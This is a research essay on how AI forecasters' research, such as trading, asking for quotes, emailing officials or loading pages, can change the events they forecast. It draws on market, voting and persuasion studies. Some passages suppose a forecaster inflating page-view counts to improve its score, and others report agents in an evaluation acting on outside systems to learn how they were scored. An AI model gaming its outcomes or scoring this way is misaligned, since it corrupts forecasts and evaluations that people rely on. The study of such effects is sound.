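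Begin and colleagues found shared errors even without misleading commentary. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each copy started with $100, and the market used the scoring rule above with b = 100. The market was shallow relative to these budgets, so a single order could move the price a lot. Under the study's trading rule, an agent that gives an answer a 95% chance when its price is 0.50 spends $45, which moves the price to 0.68.

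The agents' errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.70. With N agents, the effective number of independent forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 1.4 for these ten. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone, and adding agents up to a total of 40 didn't help. The correlation between different model families was lower, at about 0.40. These were trivia questions built around common misconceptions, on which related models may be especially likely to fail together. But if forecasters on live questions are anything like this, the ten copies that pushed the stadium price to 0.88 would be contributing little more than one opinion.

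Galanis tested whether AI traders can work out what others know from the others' orders. Three traders each received private signals that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then traded under the same logarithmic rule. Galanis told each trader how far a given purchase would move the price, which removed one source of confusion. Across 1,772 markets, the median final probability of the correct answer, as implied by the price, was close to 1 in the two easiest designs, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5 in the hardest. The hardest design required traders to reason through several layers of what the others knew about each other. In April 2026, newer models did better on every design except the hardest.

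As a test of manipulation, Galanis started some markets at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. In a market with b = 100, starting at 0.7 is like starting at 0.5 and having someone buy 85 shares before anyone else trades. The starting price made no detectable difference on average, but it had an effect in the hardest design. This fits the Manifold results, where prices recovered more slowly when traders had less independent information. An uninformative order is most likely to mislead others on questions they can't work out themselves.

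### Asking for a price

A forecaster can sometimes get a price without placing an order. In a request for quotes, a customer asks several dealers to price a particular trade, then accepts an offer or walks away. This is common in bond, currency and derivatives markets, and it also exists in prediction markets. *ParlayMarket* (2026) describes how a trader who wants to bet on a combination of outcomes often names the combination and receives a price from a market maker. A forecaster could ask for a price on "the council postpones the vote and the mayor resigns" and learn how closely a professional thinks the two events are linked.

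The dealer also learns from a request for a quote. Riggs, Onur and colleagues (2020), in *Swap trading after Dodd-Frank*, studied message records from the two largest platforms on which customers trade index credit default swaps, which insure against defaults in a group of companies. On these platforms, the dealer sees who is asking, how much they want to trade, and whether they want to buy or sell. According to *Liquidity Dynamics in RFQ Markets and Impact on Pricing* (2023), dealers also learn from what the client does next, since refusing the quoted price is evidence of what the client thinks the asset is worth. A forecaster that requests a quote and then declines to trade therefore still reveals some of its view.

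Baldauf and Mollner (2024), in *Competition and Information Leakage*, model the danger of asking several dealers for a price. Each extra dealer adds competition, but every dealer who loses the auction learns that somebody wants to trade and can trade first. In their model, the client does best to hide the direction of the trade, for example by asking for both a buying and a selling price. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes electronic requests for quotes and negotiation between AI agents as modern descendants of these dealer markets. The same leak could occur when one AI agent asks another for a price.

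Suppose that the forecaster asks five dealers for a price on 20 "yes" shares, and four of them respond by buying five shares each in the stadium market. The price reaches 0.55 before the forecaster has bought anything. If the forecaster then decides not to trade, it will see the new price, but its records will contain only its request for a price and no order whose effect it could subtract.

Some dealers trade after learning of an expected client transaction and before the client has agreed to the terms, in order to manage the risk. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, defines this practice as pre-hedging. Moore & Van Allen's *Summary of IOSCO's Pre-Hedging Final Report* explains that the definition now covers only trades that the dealer intends to benefit the client. Even so, IOSCO lists harm to prices and liquidity among the risks, according to A&O Shearman's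 *IOSCO publishes final report on pre-hedging* (2025). The trade publication FX Markets reported that during the coronavirus pandemic, some clients disclosed which currency they were buying in the hope of a better deal, and the price moved against them before their later trades.

Customers in the swaps data behaved as though exposure worried them. They contacted only about four dealers on average, and about half a dealer fewer when an order was $22 million larger. But Riggs and colleagues found no significant link between how widely customers exposed an order and what they paid. They suggest that these swaps may trade too easily for leakage to matter much. They also give another reason to ask few dealers. A dealer who beats many rivals may have misjudged the market, so dealers have less reason to bid when they face more competitors. Nobody has run a comparable study on combination bets, where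 trading is thinner and a single request would stand out more.

### Why a replayed market can't react

Developers often test trading agents on recorded market data instead of live markets. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) is one such test, built from four sets of Kalshi markets from January 2026 on Bitcoin's price, the temperature in New York and American football. Its simulator replays about 379,000 snapshots of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The agent can place orders against these offers and pays realistic fees.

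However, only recorded events change the market. If the agent buys 20 contracts in an order that would have pushed the price to 0.55, the next snapshot still shows the price recorded in January. In the Bitcoin markets, each contract had a new snapshot about every ten seconds on average, while the language-model agent acted every five minutes, so any trace of its last order was gone by the time it looked again. It traded 2,077 contracts and lost $110.62. No recorded trader copied it, sold to it at a worse price or became suspicious. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that they don't explicitly model strategic interaction with other agents.

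In the notation used earlier, a replay shows the price given do(no order), whatever the agent does, but measuring the agent's effect also requires the price given do(order). The outcome is fixed too, as in any backtest, even when the contract is about a price.

This matters for training as well as testing. In a replay, every later price comes from other people, so an agent that always assumes so will be right. Training would reinforce this assumption, and the agent would take it into live markets, where the price might reflect its own last order.

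Some backtests add an estimate of the missing impact. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to improve trading programs, charges each program for the price movement its trades would have caused. The charge grows with the square root of trade size relative to market volume, and part of it fades over time. This makes the profits more realistic, but we can't tell from a formula for average impact which traders would have changed their minds. The formula may also be wrong for a small prediction market. Under a square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. In the stadium market, 80 shares would move the price by 19 points, nearly four times as far as 20 shares.

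A researcher has to place real orders to see how other traders respond, but those traders may respond to the experiment itself. Rasooly and Rozzi cut their bets from five points to four in the follow-up because a draft of their paper was already circulating, and they worried that a run of identical five-point moves would look suspicious. Many copies of one forecaster would leave the same kind of pattern if they all probed markets with orders of the same size.

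## Experiments on asking people questions

Psychologists have studied since at least 1980 whether asking people questions, as an email to the town clerk does, changes what they do. The question-behaviour effect, sometimes called the mere-measurement effect, occurs when asking someone about an action makes that person more or less likely to take it. In many experiments, psychologists choose at random whom to ask, then compare people who were asked with people who weren't, which is the comparison that defines an observer effect.

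Nearly all of this evidence comes from people answering questions from another person or a questionnaire, often about voting or their health. The experiments with AI described below either try to persuade people or compare an AI interviewer with a human one. None measures whether an AI forecaster's question affected the event being forecast.

### Asking people whether they will vote

In an early experiment, S. J. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. About half said they would. When actually asked to volunteer, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. Sherman called such errors self-erasing because people overestimated their willingness to help, but making the prediction brought their behavior closer to it.

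Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues tried the same thing with an election in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987). On the evening before the 1984 presidential vote, callers phoned 60 students at Ohio State University and checked that they knew where and when to vote. The callers then drew slips to decide which students to ask whether they expected to vote. All 32 students they asked said yes, and the callers then asked for their main reason. Voting records showed that 26 of the 32 voted, compared with 16 of the 28 others. The question raised turnout by 23 to 25 percentage points, depending on how the researchers handled four students who said they had voted elsewhere.

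Taken at face value, this result shows the intervention term almost in isolation. Every student who was asked gave the same answer, so the answers couldn't help a forecaster tell voters from non-voters. But leaving out the four uncertain cases, turnout was 61.5% among students who weren't asked and 86.7% among those who were. A forecaster that knew these rates would expect a Brier score of 0.24 for a student who wasn't asked and 0.12 for one who was.

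However, the reported effect is probably much larger than the true one. With about 30 people in each group, a difference has to exceed roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. Greenwald and his co-authors noted that their result would not be significant after a standard correction for small samples. Their parallel experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about 10 points, which could have been due to chance.

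The next experiments, in Seattle, were larger. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) found that asking people to predict whether they would vote had no effect on turnout in the 1986 general election, when 87% of the comparison group voted anyway. The following year, callers contacted 451 voters before a lower-turnout primary. Turnout was 41% among those asked for a prediction and 34% among the rest, a borderline result. The difference came almost entirely from people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. In that group, 59% of those asked for a prediction voted, compared with 33% of the others.

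Another test during the Seattle primary used a plain factual question. Callers asked one group only whether they knew where their polling place was, and another only about the result of a Seahawks football game. Turnout was 31% in the first group and 36% in the second. The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, but these results show no sign that asking a factual question about an election gets people to vote.

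Later trials with more voters found little or no effect. Gerber, Orlich and Smith, in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the Ohio experiment in a New England town before a primary in March 2000. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, the trial included 1,160 voters and tested asking for a prediction and asking for a reason, separately and together. None of the three versions changed turnout significantly, and voters with a moderate turnout record responded no more than others. Mann (2005), in *Unintentional voter mobilization*, found no significant effect of pre-election surveys in three large experiments in Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania. However, some comparisons of people interviewed before an election with people interviewed after it have found higher turnout among those interviewed before.

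The largest of these trials covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the 2008 presidential primary. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, randomly assigned most of them to get no call and the rest to get one of three kinds of call. The table gives the estimated change in turnout, in percentage points, among people the callers reached, with standard errors in brackets.

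| Content of the call | All households | One eligible voter | Two or three eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the election and the duty to vote | −0.2 (1.5) | −0.7 (2.1) | 0.3 (2.1) |
| Reminder, and a question about intending to vote | 2.0 (1.5) | 1.1 (2.1) | 3.0 (2.1) |
| Reminder, intention question and three planning questions | 4.1 (1.7) | 9.1 (2.3) | −1.5 (2.4) |

The estimated effect of the intention question was therefore two points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5. The caller also urged people to vote, so this isn't the effect of a neutral question. Comparing the first two rows isolates the question better and gives an estimate of 2.2 points, but with a standard error of about 2. Two points is a reasonable guess at the effect of asking, though the data are also consistent with zero.

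The planning questions were about when people would go to the polls, where they would set out from and what they had planned before that. An AI forecaster has good reason to ask questions like these. If it asks the clerk "When will the notice go up, and who has to sign it?", it should get a more useful reply than if it asks "Will the vote go ahead?", but it may also prompt the clerk to get the notice signed.

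The planning questions worked only on people who were the sole eligible voter in their household. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have usually made a plan already, and those people did give fewer "don't know" answers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, such questions would have the least effect in an office that already has a firm timetable.

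### Effect sizes across many studies

Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) reviewed the early research in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* and judged the effect to be moderate. Later estimates are smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* combines 116 tests with 54,985 participants and reports an average effect of d = 0.24, where d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of this size would raise that share to nearly 60%.

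The tests with the least precise results tended to show the largest effects, as we would expect if small studies that found no effect often went unpublished. A standard correction estimates how many such studies are missing and fills them in. Here it added 18 and reduced the average effect to 0.15, or about 6 points for the same kind of behaviour.

That is still three times the estimate from Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania trial assigned five times as many people as all 116 tests combined, and it used official records. But it covered only one behaviour, and the results of the 116 tests varied far more than chance would explain, so no single average reliably predicts the effect in a new setting. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) describes a second meta-analysis, which covered 104 studies with more than two million participants and concluded that questions produce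 consistent, significant changes.

Some of the health results look large. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. But people who have said they will exercise may also be more likely to say they did. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) wrote a commentary on the review *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, comparing it with their own review, which had reached a different conclusion. They considered the case for using questions in public health limited.

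Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues updated the health review in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (2020) to cover 43 randomised studies, because several large trials with analysis plans registered in advance had appeared. They still found that asking people questions changes their behaviour. They were partly concerned about medical trials, where a questionnaire might change the habits of patients who are supposed to be getting no treatment.

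### Why a question might change behaviour

The simplest explanation is that a question draws attention to a possibility. A clerk who had never considered a postponement has to think about one to answer the email. A second explanation is that answering makes an attitude easier to recall later. If a councillor mildly dislikes the stadium and says so in a reply, that dislike may come to mind more readily at the vote. Sherman similarly suggested that people who predict an action imagine themselves doing it and think of reasons for it.

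Other explanations depend on how people want to appear. Greenwald and his Seattle co-authors called the motive a form of vanity, in which people predict they will do the respectable thing and then treat the prediction as a guide. The second 2016 meta-analysis emphasises cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and doing another.

A question may also make people think they are being watched. The Ohio callers took each student's full name and said they might call again. *Using social pressure to get out the vote* (Nyhan, 2008) describes a field experiment by Gerber, Green and Larimer in which mailings that made people's voting records public greatly increased turnout. An official who gets an unexpected email about a vote might suspect that a reporter or lawyer sent it.

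In the turnout studies, these mechanisms all push people toward voting, because voting is both the option the question mentions and the respectable thing to do. For the stadium vote, they can conflict. Attention to a possible delay makes a delay more likely, but an official who has replied that the vote will go ahead has a reason to stick to that. An official who feels watched may follow the rules more carefully, which could mean voting on schedule or postponing to correct the public notice. Across many towns, these effects could average out to zero even if the email changed the result in several of them.

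A question can also lead someone to discover a fact. The Ohio callers told students in both groups where and when to vote if they didn't know, so the comparison excludes any effect of that information. In the council example, most of the email's effect comes from the clerk opening the file and finding a legal problem. The voting experiments don't measure this kind of effect, which could be much larger than two points in the few towns where there is a problem to find.

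### Conversations meant to persuade

AI can change what people do when it is used to persuade them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots talked to British adults for about seven minutes and urged them to sign a real petition. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in one study, and 19.7 points higher in another, than among people who had a neutral chat about something else.

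*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI also beat champion debaters at changing opinions on policy. The change in opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI added about 21 pence to the average gift, and one with a professional canvasser added about 7 pence.

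Persuasion is much weaker when it has to stay hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Four in ten people in this covert group never encountered the argument. After eight weeks, the covert persuasion had shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a finer scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

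These experiments don't estimate the effect of a neutral inquiry, and the reason lies in their comparison groups as well as in the chatbots' instructions. Let b be the average outcome if nobody contacts the participants, m the effect of answering the researchers' questions and t the effect of persuasion. Everyone answers the questions, so the experiment measures

(b + m + t) − (b + m) = t.

The effect of asking, m, cancels out. In the petition study, for example, the comparison group also got an invitation to sign. In the study by Velez and colleagues, every group answered a question about basic income each week. If those questions changed anyone's mind, they did so in all the groups, and the comparison couldn't reveal it. (The formula assumes that the two effects simply add, but even without that assumption there is no group whom nobody asked.)

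The results suggest which inquiries are riskier. In the debating study, conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and the AI made about 37 claims per conversation, whereas a one-line email to a clerk contains hardly any. But claims mattered much less for action. In the second petition study, arguments about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. The effects on signing were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A forecaster's detailed questions about timing could similarly help an official follow through on something they were already inclined to do, though a chatbot instructed to get a signature will press much harder than one that only asks for a date.

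### AI interviewers

Experiments with AI interviewers come closer to a neutral inquiry. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a chat interview with either an AI or a human. Both used the same instructions and chat window, and participants knew which kind of interviewer they had. Because everyone was interviewed, the experiment can show whether AI and human interviewers get different answers, but not whether an interview changes what people do.

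*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for being polite, clear, motivating and impartial, although they knew it was an AI. An impartial manner might reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, but a question could still draw attention to an option. The ratings also don't measure what respondents did afterwards.

A suitable trial would have an AI ask one group a neutral question, have a person ask a second group the same question, and leave a third group alone. Researchers could then use public records to see what each group did. For an action that half of people take anyway, detecting an effect of two percentage points would require about 9,800 people per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A trial of that size is feasible with voters but would be much harder with council chairs. Results for voters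 also might not apply to council chairs, because an official answers on behalf of an institution and may have a duty to follow up.

### One decision-maker or a million voters

A two-point effect on one person matters more when that person has more control over the outcome. Suppose the council's chair can postpone the stadium vote alone and has a 50% chance of doing so. If the forecaster's question raises that chance to 52%, the probability of the event also rises by two points.

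Now suppose that seven councillors, including the chair, decide by majority. If the other six vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way, they split three to three 31% of the time. The chair's vote decides the outcome only when they tie, so the observer effect falls to 0.02 × 0.31, or about 0.6 percentage points.

In a referendum with a million other voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.08%. Asking one voter then changes the probability of the result by less than 0.002 percentage points. If each of the others instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, a tie is so unlikely that the effect is practically zero.

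A forecaster might poll a thousand voters. If asking raises each person's chance of voting by two percentage points, the poll adds 20 votes on average. If those votes split 60–40, one side gains 12 and the other 8, which changes the margin by four. Greenwald and colleagues calculated that calling 10,000 supporters of one candidate would produce about 2,500 extra votes. With a two-point effect, the same calls would produce 200. A forecaster also has no reason to call only one side's supporters.

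The effect isn't diluted if the same influence reaches everyone. A chatbot that shifted every voter's choice by one point in the same direction would move the vote share by one point, enough to decide a close election. A small poll can also matter more if the forecasting question is about turnout, because extra voters on either side raise it. In a town with 5,000 registered voters, those 20 additional votes would raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points, which could push it past a threshold in the question.

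## Records of deployed forecasters and of outcomes that count attention

AI forecasters already research hundreds of open questions at a time. Metaculus hosts the largest group that competes in public. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot makers forecast 348 questions there. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and the summer tournament had 274 bots. Metaculus starts a main tournament every four months and a smaller one every two weeks, according to its *FutureEval*.

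The spring bots would have made about 51,000 research runs if each had researched every question once. The actual number was lower because some bots skipped most of the questions. Many runs also involved little contact with the outside world. Metaculus operated 62 of the 173 bots itself and gave them a prepared news summary, and its twelve best bots all got their news from one supplier, AskNews.

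Other bots visit pages directly. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* reports that, among 48 bots in the spring tournament, those that scraped web pages tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), as did those that checked similar questions or markets (0.34). Neither correlation is significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. The correlation between score and number of research sources was only 0.19, compared with 0.42 in the survey of 39 bot makers, which weakens the case that more research helps bots win tournaments.

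Much of this research comes from bots that forecast badly, but their page loads affect a website just as a good forecaster's do. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, although the ten best almost tied.

Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by 15 March. It's hard to see how a search or a page load could affect either outcome.

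### Agents that trade with real money

In September 2026 the investing app Public also began offering ordinary investors AI agents that trade event contracts on Kalshi. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that a customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into rules, and the customer approves the rules before they run as fixed code. The agent can't trade outside those rules. Its orders can still move prices, but it doesn't decide for itself to place an order to see what happens.

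Bots on Polymarket are less tightly controlled. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge in AI bots that forecast outcomes from news and market signals, including some that look for signs of insider trading and alert people to bet in the same markets. Half of all settled Polymarket markets had attracted less than $5,817 in total, so many are small enough for one bot's order to matter. Nobody has published a count of these bots or their trades, and Polymarket's public records don't show whether a person or a program placed an order. The founder who told Alexander about turning $35 into $2 million was reporting on his own system, and a profit doesn't show whether the system's research affected anything.

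### What a documented case would require

None of these tournament reports or trading records documents a case where an AI forecaster's research changed an event. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the reports and records weren't designed to detect it.

To show that a particular email changed a particular vote, an investigator would have to match the forecaster's log with the clerk's inbox, then find dated evidence of what the clerk did next, such as the edit history of the council's file. That evidence is the hardest to get, because the clerk has no reason to record why she opened a file.

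The alternative is a statistical test in which Metaculus would write twice as many questions as it needs, withhold a random half from every bot, and compare how often the events in each half happen. Detecting a rise from 30% to 33% would take about 3,800 questions in each half, as in the experiment with town clerks. With 297 questions in each half per tournament and three tournaments a year, the test would take more than four years, and longer if some questions have numeric answers instead of yes or no.

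An investigator would do better to start with events that a few people decide, because a forecaster's inquiry is more likely to reach someone who can change the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 34% of Polymarket's political markets depend on a decision by an institution or someone acting for one. The investigator could also look at events whose outcome is a count of requests.

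### When looking adds to the count

Some forecasting questions are about attention, such as whether a page will pass a certain number of views, which name people will search for most, or whether a song or piece of software will reach a certain number of streams or downloads. A research action can change such an outcome without anyone noticing or reacting to it, because the view, search, stream or download is itself added to the total.

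Whether a forecaster's research changes the count it is forecasting depends on what the forecaster does. Searching for a singer's name adds a search, opening an article adds a page view, and installing a software package to inspect it adds a download. Playing a song may add a stream. Reading a song's play count or a package's download statistics doesn't change those numbers.

Suppose the question is whether the council's agenda page will get more than 60 views in June. Without any forecasters, it would get 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If views are roughly normally distributed, the chance of passing 60 is 15.9%. For a popular encyclopedia article that averages a million views a month, with a standard deviation of 50,000, the chance of passing 1.05 million is also 15.9%.

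| Extra page loads | Chance for the agenda page | Chance for the popular article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 (one forecaster, five runs) | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1,370 (274 forecasters, 5 loads each) | almost 100% | 16.5% |
| 13,700 (274 forecasters, 50 loads each) | almost 100% | 23.4% |

A single forecaster that opens the agenda once in each of five runs nearly doubles the chance of a "yes". For the popular article, all the bots in a tournament together have little effect unless each loads the page dozens of times.

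The effect of extra loads depends on how many there are relative to the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies without them. In both cases, adding a tenth of a standard deviation raises the chance by about 2.5 percentage points. That takes one view of the agenda page or 5,000 of the article. Relatively few extra loads can therefore change an outcome based on a large count if the count hardly varies or if two competitors are almost level.

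A forecaster could also easily inflate such counts to improve its score, without having to persuade anyone. Loading the agenda page fifty times, which is as many steps as Murphy's BLF can take on one question, would make a "yes" almost certain and improve the expected Brier score from 0.13 to nearly zero.

Whether a request counts depends on how the site treats automated traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tries to separate human page views from those of bots. *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) describes unusually high traffic in May and June 2025 that had looked human. After improving its detection, the foundation concluded that much of this traffic came from bots built to avoid being identified, and it revised the figures. If a question about human readers had been resolved on the original figures, the bots would have inflated the count used to resolve it without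 changing the number of human readers. If the question had asked what total Wikimedia would publish, the bots would have changed the event itself.

### The load from AI crawlers

Programs that collect web pages for AI companies generate much more automated traffic than forecasters do. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources, because they request many obscure pages that the nearest server hasn't cached.

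Smaller organisations feel the cost more directly. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler cost it more than $5,000 by downloading 73 terabytes in a month. Blocking AI crawlers cut its file downloads by about 75%.

These measurements show directly that AI systems' requests can burden a website, but they mostly concern crawlers that gather text in bulk. Forecasters generate much less traffic. If 274 bots in a tournament each loaded 50 pages for each of 300 questions, they would load about 4.1 million pages. At two megabytes a page, that is about 8 terabytes over the whole tournament, spread across thousands of sites. One crawler took about nine times as much from Read the Docs in a month.

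The load could still matter on the day of a deadline. If all 274 bots opened the council's website 50 times in the same four hours, the site would receive about one request a second. Most servers can handle that. But if the traffic crashed the town's server on 30 June and the clerk couldn't post the notice of postponement, the question would resolve "no" because of the forecasters' research.

### The Google search markets

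The best-known dispute over a market on counted attention involves a person with inside access rather than an AI forecaster. Around October 2025, Polymarket opened markets on Year in Search, Google's annual lists of popular searches. According to the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will d4vd be the #1 searched person on Google this year?*, the contract on the singer d4vd would pay out if he ranked first on the global "trending" list of people on Google's website. It drew 1,843 traders and about $20 million in volume.

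Google ranks its trending lists by growth since the previous year, not by total searches. If it measures growth as a ratio, a singer whose searches rise from 1 million to 10 million ranks above a president whose searches rise from 100 million to 200 million. A million extra searches would raise the singer's ratio from 10 to 11, but the president's only from 2 to 2.01. A ranking by ratio is therefore easier to influence through names that few people searched for the year before.

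*Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner*, by Squiffs, reported that traders still priced d4vd's chance at 0.2% on 29 November. When d4vd came first a few days later, an account called AlphaRaccoon made more than $1 million across the Google markets, and other traders suspected that an insider was behind the account.

Prosecutors later made that accusation in court. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that it had charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the confidential results in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading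 Actions*, Spagnuolo allegedly opened the data on about 15 October, began betting the next day, and looked again on 27 November. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reports that the first bets backed Kendrick Lamar and that Spagnuolo switched to d4vd after Google's internal data changed.

Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they don't flatly deny that he used internal information. They argue that the bets weren't financial instruments under US law, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

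If the allegations are true, this case is almost entirely an example of the information term. Looking at a ranking in an internal tool doesn't add a search to it, so d4vd would have come first anyway. The case also shows that investigators can match records of who looked something up with records of who traded and when. That links a lookup to a bet, but showing an observer effect would require linking the lookup to the outcome.

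A separate suspicion is that somebody inflated the searches. In *A Google Insider?*, Miguel mentions "suspicious spikes in activity" on Google Trends, the company's public charts of search interest, as a sign of possible manipulation, but gives no figures and names no suspect. The prosecutors don't allege this in their announcement, and an insider who already knew the ranking wouldn't have needed to change it. The other complaints Miguel lists, such as a premature resolution and the late addition of d4vd as an option, are about how Polymarket ran the market.

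The spikes also have an obvious innocent explanation, since d4vd was in the news over a suspected connection to a killing. Curious traders would have added some searches too. If each of the 1,843 traders in the d4vd market had searched for the name 20 times, they would have added about 37,000 searches, or 0.4% of a hypothetical total of 10 million. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because Google Trends shows relative interest, not the number of searches. Google could check its logs for bursts of searches from a few accounts or places, but without such a check the claim of inflated searches remains unproven.

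### Pressure on the people who settle a bet

In March 2026 a group of bettors tried to change a news report. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, had written about an Iranian missile that hit open ground outside Jerusalem on 10 March. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about the date of an Iranian strike, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground therefore stood to cost some bettors a lot of money.

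Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) quotes Fabian's account of what happened next. The first emails politely questioned whether the report was accurate. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of his winnings for getting the story changed. Fabian did not give in, even after a man calling himself Haim sent threats with a deadline, writing that if the bettors lost $900,000 they would spend at least as much "to finish you".

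A rewritten report could have changed how the question resolved, but not whether the missile hit the ground. The altered map of Myrnohrad and the suspected tampering with the Paris thermometer also risked changing a resolution without changing the event. A trader can also influence the event itself, or what others believe about it. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* reports that the US derivatives regulator found that Santos, a former congressman, traded a contract on the State of the Union address whose outcome he could influence, and made misleading statements about his travel plans to move the price in his favour.

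People did all of this, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI forecaster took part. Fabian's correspondents had already placed their bets and wanted a particular answer, whereas a forecaster doing research is trying to predict the answer. The cases are relevant because they show that when a question depends on one report, strangers have a reason to contact the report's writer, who can change the report that decides the question.

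The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that AI agents in an evaluation had acted on outside systems, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored. Those agents weren't forecasters, but a forecaster has a similar reason to look at the source that will settle its question. The winner of the spring tournament already opens the links in the resolution rules.

Such a forecaster with an email account might reasonably ask a reporter whether a missile had been intercepted, much as Fabian's first correspondents did. If 274 bots each sent one polite question, Fabian would have received 274 emails from strangers about one short report and could not have told which senders had money at stake.

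## What the restrictions in forecasting pipelines block

An AI forecaster can't email a reporter if its scaffold gives it no way to send email. Limiting a forecaster's tools is the simplest way to limit how its research affects the world. Several developers have described their limits in detail, but most of these limits are meant to keep a forecaster from finding the answers when it is tested on past questions. The filters therefore check what comes back from the web, not what the forecaster sends out.

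Audits of these filters measured how often later information reached AI forecasters in backtests, but didn't check whether the forecasters' requests had affected an event.

### Five systems and their tools

Murphy's BLF and Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster search the live web even when the question is old. So do two test systems. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with the prices of 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built a filter that imitates the web as it stood on a past date. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead cut off the live web and replayed three months of stored news day by day.

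| System | What it can search | What the developers filter or block | Do requests leave the machine? | Can it send messages or buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | The web, through outside search companies, and a news collection | Prediction-market sites and some pages that show current data | Yes | No |
| BLF | The web, single pages, old versions of Wikipedia, statistics, market prices | Later dates, later content, sites that may show the answer | Yes | No |
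| TimeSeek | The web | Results from after the forecast date, market prices | Yes | No |
| Agentic Time Machine | Google and single pages | Later content and anything that reveals the answer | Yes | No |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million stored news articles | Articles from after the simulated date, all web access | Only to the company that runs the model | No |

BLF has the most tools, and its scaffold provides a different set for each kind of question. It removes web search for temperature series because Murphy found that search results distracted the model from the statistics. The removal was meant to improve forecasts, but it also prevents some web queries.

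The other limits have similar reasons. Lee and colleagues withheld market prices so that the models wouldn't anchor on them. Alur and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to measure what search contributes without the crowd's forecast. Goel and colleagues closed the network to keep out later news. None of the five systems gives the model an email account or a trading account, but a backtest has little use for either, since, for example, an email sent today can't get a reply from last year.

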